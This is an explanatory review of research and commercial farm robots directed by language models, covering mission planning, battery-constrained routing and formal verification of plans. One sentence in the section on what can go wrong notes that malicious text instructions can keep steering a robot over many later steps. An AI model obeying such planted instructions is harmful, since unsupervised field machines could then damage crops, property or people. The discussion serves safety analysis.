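# Safety and assurance of farm robots directed by language models

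## What a language model does on a farm robot

Farm robots are vehicles that drive themselves through fields, orchards and greenhouses to till, spray, weed or take measurements. In current research, they range in size from four-legged robots with a camera at shin height to 40,000-pound tractors. Nearly all run on software that engineers wrote or trained for one job. Since 2025, several research groups have put a general-purpose model on top of that software, either a large language model, which takes text and answers in text, or a vision-language model, which also takes images. The appeal is mostly that users can instruct the robots more easily. Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Mission Planning in Precision Agriculture*, start from the fact that the people who will operate these robots are mostly not specialists, and find it easier to write a sentence of plain English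 than a mission file. The harm a wrong answer can do depends on where the model sits in the machine.

### The parts of the machine

A field robot first needs to establish its position. Zuzuárregui and Carpin's robot, a wheeled research platform run in a pistachio orchard, uses a satellite receiver with RTK correction. A reference station at a known spot measures the error in the satellite signal, and the receiver subtracts it, which gives a position accurate to within centimetres when reception is good. An inertial unit senses acceleration and rotation between satellite fixes. A Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that merges noisy measurements and gives the less noisy ones more weight, combines the satellite and inertial data into a running estimate of the robot's position and heading. *AgriSense* (2026), a prototype for a virtual greenhouse, does not use satellites. Its inertial unit tracks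 quick movements, and a lidar (a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses) corrects the drift that builds up.

Cameras record colour and texture, which the robot needs to tell a weed from a seedling. Lidar measures shape and distance. Obstacle detection software then marks which pixels or laser points belong to things the robot must not hit.

The path planner works on a cost map, a grid over the ground in which each cell has a penalty for driving through it, and searches for the route to the goal with the lowest total penalty. There are usually two such maps, one of the whole site and a smaller one of the area around the vehicle, which the sensors keep updating. *Agri-Sim* (2026) tested a planner without a language model in a simulated greenhouse. The planner came from ROS 2, an open-source framework that many research robots use to connect sensors, planners and motors. It brought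 a virtual robot to its goal without a collision in 45 of 50 trials. All 50 trials used the same greenhouse layout and obstacles, so the 10% failure rate reflects fairly easy conditions.

The last step is motor control, which turns the route into wheel or track speeds. Vu and Liu built a small tracked sprayer whose controller runs 100 times a second, with a separate circuit board for the pumps (*Context-Aware Adaptive Pesticide Spraying for Agricultural Robots under Changing Weather and Terrain*, 2026).

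### Why farmland is hard for it

Fields are difficult for autonomous machines, even though they have no traffic lights and few vehicles. *The rise of the autonomous farm*, a TechRadar article by a manager at the American machinery maker John Deere, acknowledges that a field looks easier than a street. But the software has to tell an object blowing across the ground from an animal, and dust and rain reduce visibility. The crop also keeps growing, so leaves may block a lane by July that was clear in spring, and a map from April no longer matches the field.

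Sunlight is a problem too. Gaurav Bansal, an engineering director at Deere's subsidiary Blue River Technology, said in Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor* (2022) that Deere's driverless tractor performs better in the dark, under its own lamps, because by day the sun and shadows change with the place and the direction of travel. Deere added lidar to its orchard tractor because the canopy can block the satellite signal, according to Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Unveils New Autonomous Machines* (2025).

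The ground can also push a robot off course. On a mango farm, Vu and Liu found that their sprayer strayed sideways from its planned line by an average of 3.8 cm at 0.5 metres per second and 6.9 cm at 1.5 metres per second. They attributed this to slipping on surfaces such as sand and grass. A few centimetres matter little to a light robot in a wide row, but the measurements come only from ground the robot could cross, and deep mud could stop it.

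Poor connectivity may be the difficulty that affects language models most directly, since the larger ones run in data centres. Zuzuárregui and Carpin assume that the robot has no network in the orchard. *One For All* (2025), a follow-up to their work, reports a connection only at certain points of the test farm, so its model produces the whole plan at once and the user gets no feedback during the mission.

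### Four places for a language model

A language model can write the mission plan before the robot leaves. The farmer types a request, the model returns an ordered list of tasks and places, and the robot carries it out offline. Zuzuárregui and Carpin's planner, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, writes the plan in seconds. Taking minutes would also be safe, because the robot is still parked. But a bad plan spoils the whole mission. It sends the robot to the wrong trees or farther than its battery allows, and the robot can't get a better plan from the model once it is in the orchard.

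At the other extreme, the model chooses every movement from the camera image. In *AgriVLN* (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model received an instruction in everyday speech and the current image from a front camera, then picked one of four actions: forward, rotate left, rotate right or stop. The researchers compared its choices with video recorded while people steered a robot dog along the right route, so the model never drove the robot itself. It succeeded in 47% of episodes. On the same recordings, a later method, *TEA-AgriVLN* (2026), succeeded in 54% and people in 87%.

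In this role a late answer can be as bad as a wrong one. Vu and Liu timed six commercial models on a less urgent task, sorting the trees on a map into rows, and the average reply took between 2.9 seconds (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) and 11.7 seconds (OpenAI's GPT-4.1). Deere's orchard tractor sprays at 2.5 miles per hour, or about 1.1 metres per second, so it would travel between 3 and 13 metres while waiting for a reply. Newer models, or smaller ones on board, may well be quicker. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that turn images and instructions directly into robot movements, puts the limit for self-driving cars at under 100 milliseconds, in which time the orchard tractor would travel 11 centimetres. A slow farm robot can tolerate a longer delay than that, but hardly one in which it travels 13 metres. A model in this role can cause any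 of the physical accidents a vehicle can have.

In a third arrangement, ordinary software does the driving and consults the model only when it encounters something unexpected. Rachwał, Majek and colleagues (2025), in *RAI*, tried this on a simulated orchard tractor, where the model could replan the route, drive over the obstacle, give a light or sound signal, or abort. The model must answer faster if the tractor keeps moving while it waits. If the tractor stops first, a ten-second wait only delays the work. The potential damage comes from misjudging whether the obstacle is a branch or something alive.

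Finally, the model can interpret measurements or report on them. In *AgriSense*, a vision-language model uses the greenhouse's sensor readings to propose zones for the robot to visit, and a proposal becomes a navigation request only after a separate validation step. Interpretation can cause harm when it leads to a treatment, although this job is not urgent and looks like the harmless one of the four.

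Vu and Liu used Gemini 2.5 Flash to direct a spraying robot. They gave the model camera pictures, a map marked with the wind direction, the weather, the crop and the type of pesticide, and it returned a travel speed and a spray flow for each tree. They ran the robot in a patch of woodland with 497 trees in rough rows and on a mango farm with 204. As the wind in the woodland rose from 2.3 to 3.5 metres per second, the average travel speed fell from 0.93 to 0.55. When the model set the flow, droplets covered 26.4% of the test cards among the leaves, compared with 61.7% at a fixed flow. Vu and Liu interpret the lower coverage as less runoff and less waste.

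That may be right, but the result is hard to interpret. The model's chosen flow varied only between about 2.7 and 3.0 litres a minute, so either the fixed flow was much higher or something other than flow explains the gap. The test cards also record droplets rather than dead insects, and lower coverage is an improvement only if the pests still die.

The same robot illustrates how a design can limit what the model damages. Its controller tries out many possible next moves and favours those with the lowest total cost, and the model's speed enters as one term of that cost:

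cost = distance from the path + 1,000 × predicted collision + 20 × |actual speed − model's speed|

(The distance term has its own weights, 20 and 5.) The controller's weights make avoiding a collision that the lidar can foresee far more important than matching the model's speed. A bad speed from the model therefore makes the robot too fast or too slow, but the controller still steers around what the lidar detects. The dose has no similar safeguard. Vu and Liu describe output rules that the model must follow, which are a weaker protection than a hard limit on the pump. Xu (2026), in the general survey *AI Agent Systems*, recommends a similar division for anything that acts in real time, with a language model for planning and specialised controllers to meet the timing and safety limits.

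### What farmers can buy

All the systems above are research prototypes. The driverless tractors on the market come from a different line of work.

Deere's first driverless tractor, from 2022, relies on a convolutional neural network, a type designed for images. The network has 10 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for OpenVLA, a well-known open model that controls robots from language. It assigns every pixel to one of five classes: ground, sky, trees, large objects, or the implement behind the tractor. It processes a new frame every 330 milliseconds, and the tractor stops if an unknown object appears within roughly 10 metres. Several people then review the images remotely. If they all agree that it was a false alarm, they restart the tractor, a process that takes about 23 seconds, according to Bansal.

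The second generation extends the perception range to 24 metres and classifies images in milliseconds. John Deere (2025) announced it as an upgrade kit with 16 cameras for tillage tractors. The orchard version has seven cameras and three lidar sensors and, according to AgWeb's *John Deere Introducing Next Generation Perception Autonomy Kits*, will be available in limited quantities in 2026. Other farm machines on sale also use purpose-built vision. TechTarget's *AI and robotics yield bumper crops down on the farm* reports that farmers used Deere's weed-spotting sprayer on five million acres in 2025.

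John Deere's release does not mention a language model, and its product page offers monitoring by phone and an alert when the tractor senses an obstacle. When the Japanese manufacturer Kubota announced the sale of an autonomous orchard and vineyard tractor in January 2026, its North American technology chief did mention "voice recognition capabilities", but he linked them to assigning tasks and labour, not to steering (Power Progress, *Kubota unveils autonomous solution, concept robot*, 2026). A press release that doesn't mention a language model is weak evidence that the tractor lacks one, although a company that used one to drive a tractor would have every commercial reason to advertise it.

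Cognitive Pilot, a Russian developer, has presented a voice assistant for its driverless mini-tractor, which has no cab. The assistant runs on the firm's own generative network. According to Kommersant's *Разговор с трактором* ("A conversation with the tractor"), it can control the robot's functions directly, so the machine stops or keeps moving when the operator says "stop" or "continue moving". An independent computer-vision system is supposed to prevent harm even when a command is wrong. If the connection drops, onboard software takes over and, the developer says, only the advanced forecasting is lost. According to the press release relayed in 72news.ru's *Голосового ИИ-помощника для управления беспилотными тракторами создали в России*, customers already use the mini-tractors and had asked for a way to talk to them.

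These are the company's claims, and no independent test supports them. If they are accurate, a language model can start and stop at least one commercial machine by late 2026, though this falls well short of steering it. It would then be too strong to say that no commercial farm vehicle moves on a language model's output.

### What can go wrong

Deere's engineers had not thought to train their detector on insects, and at night, with the lights on, a single moth could stop the 40,000-pound tractor. Reliability means that a machine does its task, and safety means that it does no harm. A tractor kept still by moths is safe but unreliable. Teaching the network to ignore insects fixes the reliability problem, but safety now depends on the network never mistaking something larger for a moth.

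The most serious harm a farm robot can do is hit a person or an animal, and the detectors on commercial tractors are there mainly to prevent this. A robot can also stray onto a road or a neighbour's land, roll over on a slope, get stuck, or run out of power far from the charger. Planning can't easily eliminate this last risk because, as Zuzuárregui and Carpin point out, nobody knows exactly how much energy a trip will take until the robot has made it. The robot can also measure or treat the crop wrongly, causing damage that shows only later.

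Li and colleagues focus on that delayed damage in their discussion of outdoor robots. A robot that confuses crops, weeds or treatment areas may put pesticide, herbicide or fertiliser in the wrong place, and the harm to the crop or the soil can accumulate before anyone notices. Catching slow damage requires regular checks, but they rate human supervision in the field "Very Low", the lowest of the six settings they compare, which range from cars to hospitals. They worry about deliberate attacks for the same reason. Earlier experiments found that the effect of a malicious text instruction often persists over many later steps, and a field robot may work for hours with nobody watching.

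They rate the severity of field accidents as only "Moderate", below their ratings for cars and factories. That seems low for a heavy tractor, and probably reflects the risks they list for this setting, which include contamination, fragile performance and thin supervision but not collisions. They also say that evidence from agriculture itself is scarce, and call the field a "stress case" for outdoor robustness rather than a mature area of use. They extrapolate much of their concern about sun, dust and mud from general robot benchmarks, most of which run in simulation.

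## From a farmer's request to a mission plan

When a language model plans the whole mission in advance, a person can read the plan before the robot moves, but reading it may not help much. A plan can follow every rule of its format, ask only for things the robot can do, and still send it to the wrong trees. The planner that Zuzuárregui and Carpin built at the University of California, Merced, makes it easy to see how this happens, because the language model does only one step and ordinary software does the rest.

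### From the sentence to the robot

The user types a request, such as the researchers' example of taking pictures of the yellow trees in the northern half of the farm. The planner sends it to GPT-4o with two files. One is a map in GeoJSON, a common text format for geographic data, with each tree's GPS position and, if available, its age, type and past yield. The other is a schema, a formal description of a valid plan. It lists the tasks the robot can perform, the details each task needs, and how tasks may follow or contain one another. *One For All* lists four tasks for the Merced robot: drive to a GPS position, read the temperature, take a thermal image and measure carbon dioxide.

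ChatGPT wrote the first version of the schema from an IEEE standard for describing robot tasks. Zuzuárregui and Carpin then added the robot's tasks and the rules on structure by hand. Someone who knows the machine has to repeat this manual work for every new robot.

GPT-4o returns the plan in XML, a text format that puts each item between named tags and allows items inside other items. The plan states what the robot should do and where, but not how to drive there. A validator, a conventional program, checks the plan against the schema. If it finds a mistake, it sends the plan and the error message back to GPT-4o for correction, without human involvement. One round of correction fixed every mistake the researchers observed.

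The plan then goes over the network to the robot, which repeats the validation in case the transfer went wrong. This is the last check on the plan's form. Software on the robot confirms that the machine is ready and converts the XML into a behaviour tree, a tree-shaped program that picks each task based on the results of earlier ones. In the example, the robot drives to a tree and takes a picture, and the result (yellow or not) determines which branch of the program runs next. The ROS 2 navigation software drives the robot and steers it around obstacles. GPT-4o now affects the robot only through what it wrote earlier. The coordinates matter most, because GPT-4o had to work out from the map which trees count as northern.

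### What the schema lets through

The schema rules out tasks the robot has no equipment for, tasks with missing details, and structures the robot couldn't turn into a behaviour tree. This is useful because GPT-4o sometimes broke the schema on its first attempt.

However, the coordinates of the wrong tree pass the check because they have the same format as those of the right one. A route longer than the battery allows, or steps in an order the farmer didn't want, would also pass. Engineers could tighten the schema somewhat, since the XML schema language can restrict a number to a range, which would keep every destination inside a rectangle around the farm. But other software would have to check whether the battery can cover the whole route, and no format rule can establish which tree the farmer meant.

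One ambiguous test request told the robot to measure carbon dioxide at a tree in the middle of the orchard and, if the reading was low, to "take 2 pictures of nearby trees". Zuzuárregui and Carpin meant one picture each of two trees, but GPT-4o planned two pictures of a single tree with every setting they tried. They got the plan they wanted only after rewriting the sentence to ask for two different trees and a picture of each.

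Both plans are valid and make good behaviour trees. The mistake means one missing picture when the robot is using a camera, but the same misreading with a sprayer would give one tree a double dose and its neighbour none.

### Requests that need a sense of space

Zuzuárregui and Carpin report giving eleven requests to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and judging the resulting plans by hand. All eleven plans had correct syntax and feasible paths.

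Five of the requests required no reasoning about space. The simplest was for three pictures in a row of five trees, and the hardest had five conditions, so each reading determined what the robot should measure next. All five succeeded, although the researchers admit some conditional missions needed more detailed wording than a non-specialist would easily produce.

Only one of the six spatial requests succeeded. Two asked the robot to trace the four corners of the farm, once as the corners of a rectangle and once by compass direction, and both routes came close but missed. A request for samples in the north, centre and east failed, as did two that combined locations with conditions. The successful request was to sample as many trees as possible within 100 metres, and the plan covered about 17 metres. Zuzuárregui and Carpin judged it technically correct but extremely suboptimal, presumably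 because 17 metres is within the limit, though a grower who wanted 100 metres of data would probably consider it a failure.

Each request received only one verdict, so we cannot tell how often GPT-4o would have failed on a second try. The results are also dated. Still, the difference between five out of five and one out of six is hard to attribute to chance.

### A battery that drains unpredictably

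The 100-metre request was a small version of a much older problem that mathematicians call orienteering, after the sport. Suppose a grower wants data from as many trees as possible on one charge. Some trees matter more than others, so each has a number called its reward. The robot must collect as much reward as it can and still reach the charging point. This is hard even when every distance is known, because the number of possible routes grows very quickly as trees are added.

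On a farm the energy for each leg is also partly random. The task is then to choose the route *P* that solves

maximise R(P), subject to Pr[C(P) > B] ≤ P_f

where R(P) is the total reward along the route, C(P) the energy it turns out to cost, B the energy available, and P_f the risk of running out that the user accepts. Carpin (2024), in *Solving Stochastic Orienteering Problems with Chance Constraints Using Monte Carlo Tree Search*, spells out what that risk means in practice: the robot stops before it reaches the charging point and someone has to go and fetch it.

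No route is completely safe in Carpin's simulations, because any leg could in principle use up the whole battery. A leg of length *d* uses 0.5*d* units of energy plus a random amount that averages another 0.5*d*. The random part follows an exponential distribution, so it is usually small but has no upper limit. A leg therefore uses *d* on average, but about one in twenty uses more than 2*d* (the probability is e⁻³). A user who demanded zero risk would leave the robot with no permitted route. A lower accepted risk is possible, but it generally means visiting fewer trees.

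When GPT-4o explained its plans, it described something like a greedy strategy, which takes the most attractive next stop each time. Zuzuárregui and Carpin therefore gave the robot a dedicated solver from their earlier paper, *Solving Stochastic Orienteering Problems with Chance Constraints Using a GNN* (2024). The solver explores possible sequences of stops, and a small neural network estimates, for each possible next stop, how much reward will follow and how likely the robot is to run out of energy. After the robot drives each leg, the solver subtracts the energy actually used and searches again from the new position. The network takes up 8.4 megabytes, and planning a whole trip with up to 40 possible stops took under half a second on a desktop computer.

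Zuzuárregui and Carpin compared the model alone, the model with this solver, and an exact solver in 100 simulated trials for each orchard size. "Over limit" is the share of trials in which the robot exceeded its budget.

| Trees | GPT-4o alone: reward | Over limit | GPT-4o with solver: reward | Over limit | Exact solver: reward | Over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.095 | 4% | 2.092 | 11% | 3.414 | 12% |
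| 30 | 2.531 | 10% | 5.592 | 9% | 6.973 | 10% |
| 40 | 2.710 | 13% | 5.785 | 7% | 8.843 | 10% |

With 30 or 40 trees, the solver more than doubled the reward, so the robot clearly collected more data per charge. With 20 trees, the solver added nothing, and GPT-4o alone broke the limit in 4% of trials, against 11% with the solver. Chance would produce a gap at least that wide in about one comparison in ten, so it isn't strong evidence that GPT-4o alone was the safer planner. The table doesn't show that the solver made the robot safer either, because each arrangement went over the limit 27 times over all 300 trials.

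Another reason for caution is that the failure rates for GPT-4o alone (4%, 10% and 13%) are exactly those the 2024 paper gives for the solver on maps of the same sizes, and the exact solver's results are identical in both papers. This may be a coincidence, but if it is a copying error, nobody outside the laboratory knows how often GPT-4o alone left the robot stranded. The finding that the solver collects more reward is more reliable, because the rewards differ between the papers.

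The exact solver only estimates the risk, using random samples of the travel costs. It stops after ten minutes with the best route found so far, and it fixes the whole route before departure. On these maps, its routes still collected the most reward at a similar risk. A ten-minute wait might be acceptable for a robot that is parked anyway.

A dedicated solver can also exceed the accepted risk on maps larger than those it was trained on. Zuzuárregui and Carpin trained theirs on maps with 20 to 40 stops and accepted a 10% risk of exceeding the budget. On maps with 60 and 70 stops, it exceeded the budget in 30% and 40% of trials, respectively. They brought the rate back below 10% by setting a stricter limit than they wanted, which works only if someone has tested maps of that size beforehand.

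In the pistachio orchard, GPT-4o and the solver worked together as intended. GPT-4o's plan included far more trees than the battery allowed, and the solver cut the trip to a few trees so that the robot reached its end point.

### Adding a robot arm

The follow-up, *One For All*, added a robot arm with a camera and gripper. The planner now sends GPT-4o the schemas of both robots, and the model has to infer from the request which one should do the job. It usually chose correctly. When a request was too vague, it returned no plan and replied that it didn't understand the request, which is much better than photographing one tree twice. It could also be too cautious. When asked to find an orange tree, it struggled to produce a plan because the map contained only pistachios, although the robot could have gone to look.

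Seven of the ten requests listed in the paper succeeded. One of the three that failed had worked before. It was a request for the wheeled robot, with five conditions and no spatial reasoning. Between the two papers, the researchers had switched to the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, shortened the schema and added the files for the second robot, and any of these changes could have caused the failure. An owner would need to repeat the old tests after every such update, including the supplier's updates to the model.

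The model also failed on the shortest request, to turn the gripper left. It could handle "turn left" as an absolute movement, but not as a movement relative to the gripper's own position. It also could not plan camera positions around an object. Each joint of the arm turns about a different axis, and the model got the rotations wrong even when it was given a description of the axes. The researchers solved this by writing a task that photographs an object from several sides. The model only has to name the task, and conventional software works out the angles. The researchers had also taken the geometry away from the language model when they dealt with the battery.

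### Newer models

The weakness has shrunk since GPT-4o but hasn't disappeared. *As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026), the closest thing to a repeat test, ran several of the old requests five times each. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the plans, and OpenAI's GPT-5 served as a judge in a new loop of formal checks. The four-corners request now succeeded every time, as did requests that combined locations with conditions, but the request for samples in the north, centre and east succeeded in only two of five attempts.

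The comparison isn't like for like, because the system could retry up to ten times per mission and the new map includes the farm's outline as a polygon. A polygon is a list of corner points, so tracing the corners may have required only copying four coordinates instead of solving a geometry problem. The formal checks had no conflict to resolve in any of the four-corners runs, which suggests that the success came from the better model or the better map.

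The same researchers still list spatial understanding as a limitation. In their example, a farmer misjudged the length of his field and asked for a 300-foot row of seeds, when the field was about 285 by 275 feet. The model had the field's dimensions but planned the row anyway, which would have taken the robot over the edge, a more worrying error than a missed corner. The researchers count what appears to be the same request as a success in five out of five attempts, because they define success as a plan that matches what the farmer asked for.

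Requests like this may be typical. The researchers collected about 50 requests from two vegetable farms, and the examples they give are about rows, distances and spacing. None of the collected requests used conditions, but GPT-4o's best results in the 2025 tests were on requests that did.

Poor arithmetic is probably no longer the main obstacle for the strongest models. *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) tested 14 models on raw GPS coordinates without tools. GPT-5.1 scored 99.9% on both the distance and the bearing between two points. Other models did far worse, and the average score for calculating a polygon's area was under 25%. The points were cities, often thousands of kilometres apart, so these results don't transfer directly to a two-acre field. A planner could use a calculator, but it would still have to decide which points "the east side" refers to and include a step comparing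 the row with the field.

In *From Vision to Harvest*, Inukollu, Zaman and colleagues (2026) gave newer models a harder spatial task. From a photograph of apple or citrus trees, the model had to assign fruit to several picking arms and give each fruit's position in metres. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Pro placed 94% of the apples within a metre of their true position but only 42% within 25 centimetres. For citrus, it placed 99% within a metre and 7% within 25 centimetres. A ripe apple is less than 10 centimetres wide, so a gripper that was off by 25 centimetres would miss it.

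The instructions also stated that the arms share a rail and can't pass each other. GPT-5.5-Pro broke this rule in about 42% of the apple scenes and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in 38%. These figures are somewhat doubtful because, according to a note under the results, the researchers did not record such conflicts, and one model's hit rate rises as the margin gets tighter, which is impossible. The task also involved judging depth from a photograph, which is a different skill from reading a map marked with coordinates. Still, the finding that a model can be given a correct rule and plan against it is consistent with the 300-foot row, where the prompt also included the field's size.

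### Planning once, without a connection

The Merced robot has no network in the orchard, so it has only the branches that the large model wrote into the behaviour tree at the start. If a task fails or a reading is low, the robot can follow a branch for that case if one exists. The navigation software can go around a fallen branch, and the solver can skip some of the orchard's trees when the battery drains faster than expected. But if the sensor breaks or half the orchard is flooded, nothing on board can work out another way to get the farmer what he wanted.

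Writing more branches in advance helps only up to a point. A plan with a separate ending for each combination of five yes-or-no readings needs 32 endings, and longer plans bring more errors. In Zuzuárregui and Carpin's 2026 tests, the system had to correct more syntax errors as the number of tasks increased. The robot also can't ask the farmer what "nearby trees" meant once it is among them.

An open model, whose weights anyone can download, could in principle run on the robot and replan there, but open models tend to lose track of long tasks. Mahmud, Dhurubo and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Thought and Action*, studied this on an indoor robot whose language model chooses one software tool, checks the result, then chooses the next. Working this way, open models repeated actions, got stuck in loops or drifted from the instruction.

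Their remedy, MetaTool, makes the model write out the sequence of steps first and keeps that plan in view throughout the task. It then blocks every tool except the next one in the plan, unless the model explicitly replans. In the hardest test, the robot had to follow a person to a place with a red shelf, handle unrelated requests, and then lead the person back. In 20 simulated runs, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B improved from 8 successes to 14, and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B from 6 to 11. Keeping the plan in view without blocking other tools raised their successes only to 10 and 7, respectively. The closed model GPT-4o improved from 11 to 15 when the prompt told it to plan, and blocking other tools brought no further improvement.

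Mahmud and colleagues treat these numbers only as trends because each setting had 20 runs. On the real robot, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded in 30 of 40 runs with MetaTool and 23 without it. In a separate measurement over 40 trials, repeated calls fell from 19% to 6% of all tool calls.

MetaTool makes the open models work more like the Merced planner, which settles the plan first and then sticks to it. With a behaviour tree, the robot can't lose its place in the plan, because the language model no longer controls the sequence. The study does not show that an orchard robot could replan on its own, since the models ran on a cloud service and the robot was online throughout. Incorrect or invented plans were still the most common fault, in 10 of the 40 runs, and a robot that sticks to such a plan will carry out the mistake.

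## Checking a mission plan before the robot moves

Before the robot moves, Zuzuárregui and Carpin's original planner checks only the format of a mission plan. Their 2026 system also compares the plan with the farmer's request, using a method developed for computer chips and communication protocols. The system checks the order of tasks well, but it probably approved the 300-foot row that was too long for its field.

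### Searching every possible run

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written requirement, called a specification. The Merced system does this by model checking. An engineer or a program first describes the plan as a model, which is a set of states and the steps between them. A program called a model checker then searches all the runs, which are the possible paths through the model from start to finish, for one that breaks the specification.

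A plan that branches on five yes-or-no readings can have 32 runs. Someone testing the plan in a simulator might try ten of them and miss the one that sends the robot to the wrong tree. A model checker covers all 32, and if it finds a bad run, it outputs that run as a counterexample.

The specification has to be in a language with no room for interpretation. Linear temporal logic takes statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the pump is off", and joins them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). It then adds operators for time:

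| Operator | Meaning | Farm example |
|---|---|---|
| X p (next) | p is true at the next step | arrive ∧ X measure: the robot arrives at a tree and measures it in the very next step |
| F p (finally) | p is true now or at some later step | F docked: the robot gets back to its charger at some point |
| p U q (until) | q becomes true at some step, and p is true at every step before that | pumpOff U atFirstTree: the pump stays off until the robot reaches the first tree |
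| G p (always) | p is true at every step | G insideField: the robot never leaves the field |

The formula F docked requires only that the robot docks eventually, so a robot that takes three days to reach its charger satisfies it. The proof also applies only to the model used for checking. If that model leaves out the battery, a verified plan can still strand the robot with no charge.

### Two copies of Claude and a judge

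In Zuzuárregui and Carpin's system, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 each receive the farmer's sentence, the map and the list of tasks the robot can do. One copy writes the mission plan, and the other writes the specification without seeing the plan. They exchange only the number of tasks each found in the sentence, and they must agree on that number before the process continues. When the researchers let them share more, even trivial information biased their answers.

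Conventional software translates the plan into the modelling language of SPIN, a widely used model checker. Spot, a software library for temporal logic, turns the formula into an automaton, a diagram of states and arrows that accepts exactly the runs the formula allows. Spot then generates sample runs. GPT-5 receives the samples, the farmer's sentence and the map, and judges whether the samples match the request. The researchers chose a judge from a different company because a model might favour its own provider's output.

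If GPT-5 rejects the samples, Claude rewrites the formula. Otherwise, SPIN checks the plan against the formula, and the plan goes back to Claude if it violates the formula.

A rejection by GPT-5 therefore always counts against the formula, and a rejection by SPIN always counts against the plan. Suppose Claude has written a correct plan and formula, but GPT-5 misreads the request. Claude then rewrites the formula until GPT-5 accepts it, SPIN finds that the correct plan violates the new formula, and Claude rewrites the plan as well. Zuzuárregui and Carpin acknowledge that the judge could be wrong, but they needed a fixed rule because otherwise the models could keep switching their answers.

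### From a sentence to a formula

The researchers' worked example asks the robot to drive to the northernmost tree and take a temperature reading. If the reading is below 30°C, the robot should measure carbon dioxide, and otherwise it should take a thermal picture. Claude wrote this formula:

moveToNorthMostTree ∧ X(takeTempReading ∧ X(((temp < 30) ∧ X takeCO2Reading) ∨ ((temp ≥ 30) ∧ X takeThermalPic)))

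Each X moves one step forward in time. The robot drives to the tree, takes the temperature, gets a low or high reading, and then does the task assigned to that result. One sample run from Spot consists of the drive, the temperature reading, a low temperature and the carbon dioxide reading. SPIN checks both temperatures, so it would catch a plan that swapped the two branches.

The check would not catch every error. The formula contains no coordinates, and moveToNorthMostTree is only a label. If the plan attached that label to a tree in the south, the order of tasks would still be correct. The formula also places no condition on anything after the fourth step. If the plan ended with an extra drive onto the neighbour's land, only the agreed number of tasks would rule it out. The formula is also stricter than the farmer's request in one respect. X requires the temperature reading immediately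 after the drive, so a plan that first waited for the sensor to settle would fail.

### Whether the formula is right

SPIN's result is reliable only if the formula is correct. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and found that leading language models get the syntax of temporal logic right more than 90% of the time but often miss the intended meaning. They warn that a checker with a wrong formula can pass an unsafe plan, which is worse than no check if it makes people trust the plan.

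Dantas and colleagues' starkest numbers are for PDDL, a formal language for describing planning problems. GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases on one benchmark, but only 24.8% of its answers had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. These figures are probably too pessimistic for Claude's short formulas, since those are in a different language and GPT-4o is an older model. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main conclusions the lowest certainty rating.

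Newer models do better on at least one related task. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had language models turn plans into a formal model and a formula, then ran a model checker on them. GPT-5 scored an F1 of 96.3% at telling good plans from bad ones on a simplified benchmark (F1 falls with both missed cases and false alarms). But as Dantas and colleagues point out, nobody verified that the formal models GPT-5 wrote had the right meaning, and a wrong model can still lead to the right verdict. The Merced system avoids half of this problem because conventional software translates the plan and a language model writes only the formula.

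Another approach is to limit what the translator can output. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) breaks the translation into questions with a fixed set of answers and uses a classifier to choose among them. On three benchmarks, this method was at least as accurate as the best language models that can run locally, and it used as little as a tenth of the time and energy. It could suit a robot without a network connection. It should also prevent mismatched parentheses, which caused many of the retries at Merced, although a well-formed formula can still have the wrong meaning.

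### Results from 70 attempts

Zuzuárregui and Carpin ran 14 missions five times each. Some requests were explicit, with numbers such as "less than 30°C", some were implicit, with vaguer terms such as "low", and the rest came from farm workers and managers. An attempt succeeded if all three models agreed, SPIN verified the plan, and the plan matched what the user wanted. A conflict meant that GPT-5 rejected the formula or SPIN found a violation.

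| Requests | Successes | Conflicts | Conflicts resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 24 of 25 | 6 | 5 |
| Implicit | 19 of 25 | 10 | 5 |
| From farmers | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

The robot ran only in simulation. Simulation is enough to judge whether a plan matches a request, but it shows little about how the plan would work in a real field.

All six failures with implicit wording came from two missions: the request for samples in the north, centre and east, and a mission with nested if-else conditions. The nested mission succeeded in all five attempts with explicit wording but in only two with implicit wording. Another mission, with five nested conditions, succeeded four times with explicit wording and five times with implicit wording, a difference that could easily be chance.

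It is harder to determine how much the checks helped, partly because the researchers ran no comparison without them. If no attempt had more than one conflict, 53 of the 70 attempts succeeded without a conflict, and resolving conflicts raised the total to 63. But in some of those ten conflicts, the plan may have been right and the formula wrong. The researchers describe one conflict in detail, and in that case Claude had to correct the formula.

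The most useful number for safety would be how often the system approved a wrong plan, since such a plan could send a robot into a ditch, while a refusal only delays the farmer. The results combine wrongly approved plans and missions that never got approval into a single count of failures.

The perfect score for the farmers' requests is limited evidence of how well the system works. The researchers selected requests that the robot could handle, and only four appear in the results. To run them, the researchers expanded the robot's set of actions from five to nine, adding relative movements and a seeder, and wrote three lines of instructions for the seeder. Because the requests had no conditions, each plan had only one possible sequence of actions, so an exhaustive search had almost nothing to explore. The checks found no conflict in any of the 20 attempts, and the plans would presumably have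 succeeded without them.

### The 300-foot row

One of those four requests was "Plant 300 feet long bean, skip one row, plant Chinese bittermelon". This was probably the row that didn't fit in a field of about 285 by 275 feet, although Zuzuárregui and Carpin don't say so. The length is the same, and a field of that size covers 1.8 acres, close to the "two-acre plot" that they mention in connection with the long beans. If so, the system verified, five times in a row, a plan that would have taken the robot at least 15 feet past the edge of the field. (The field's diagonal is almost 400 feet, so the row would fit at a slant, but it would then cut across all the other rows.)

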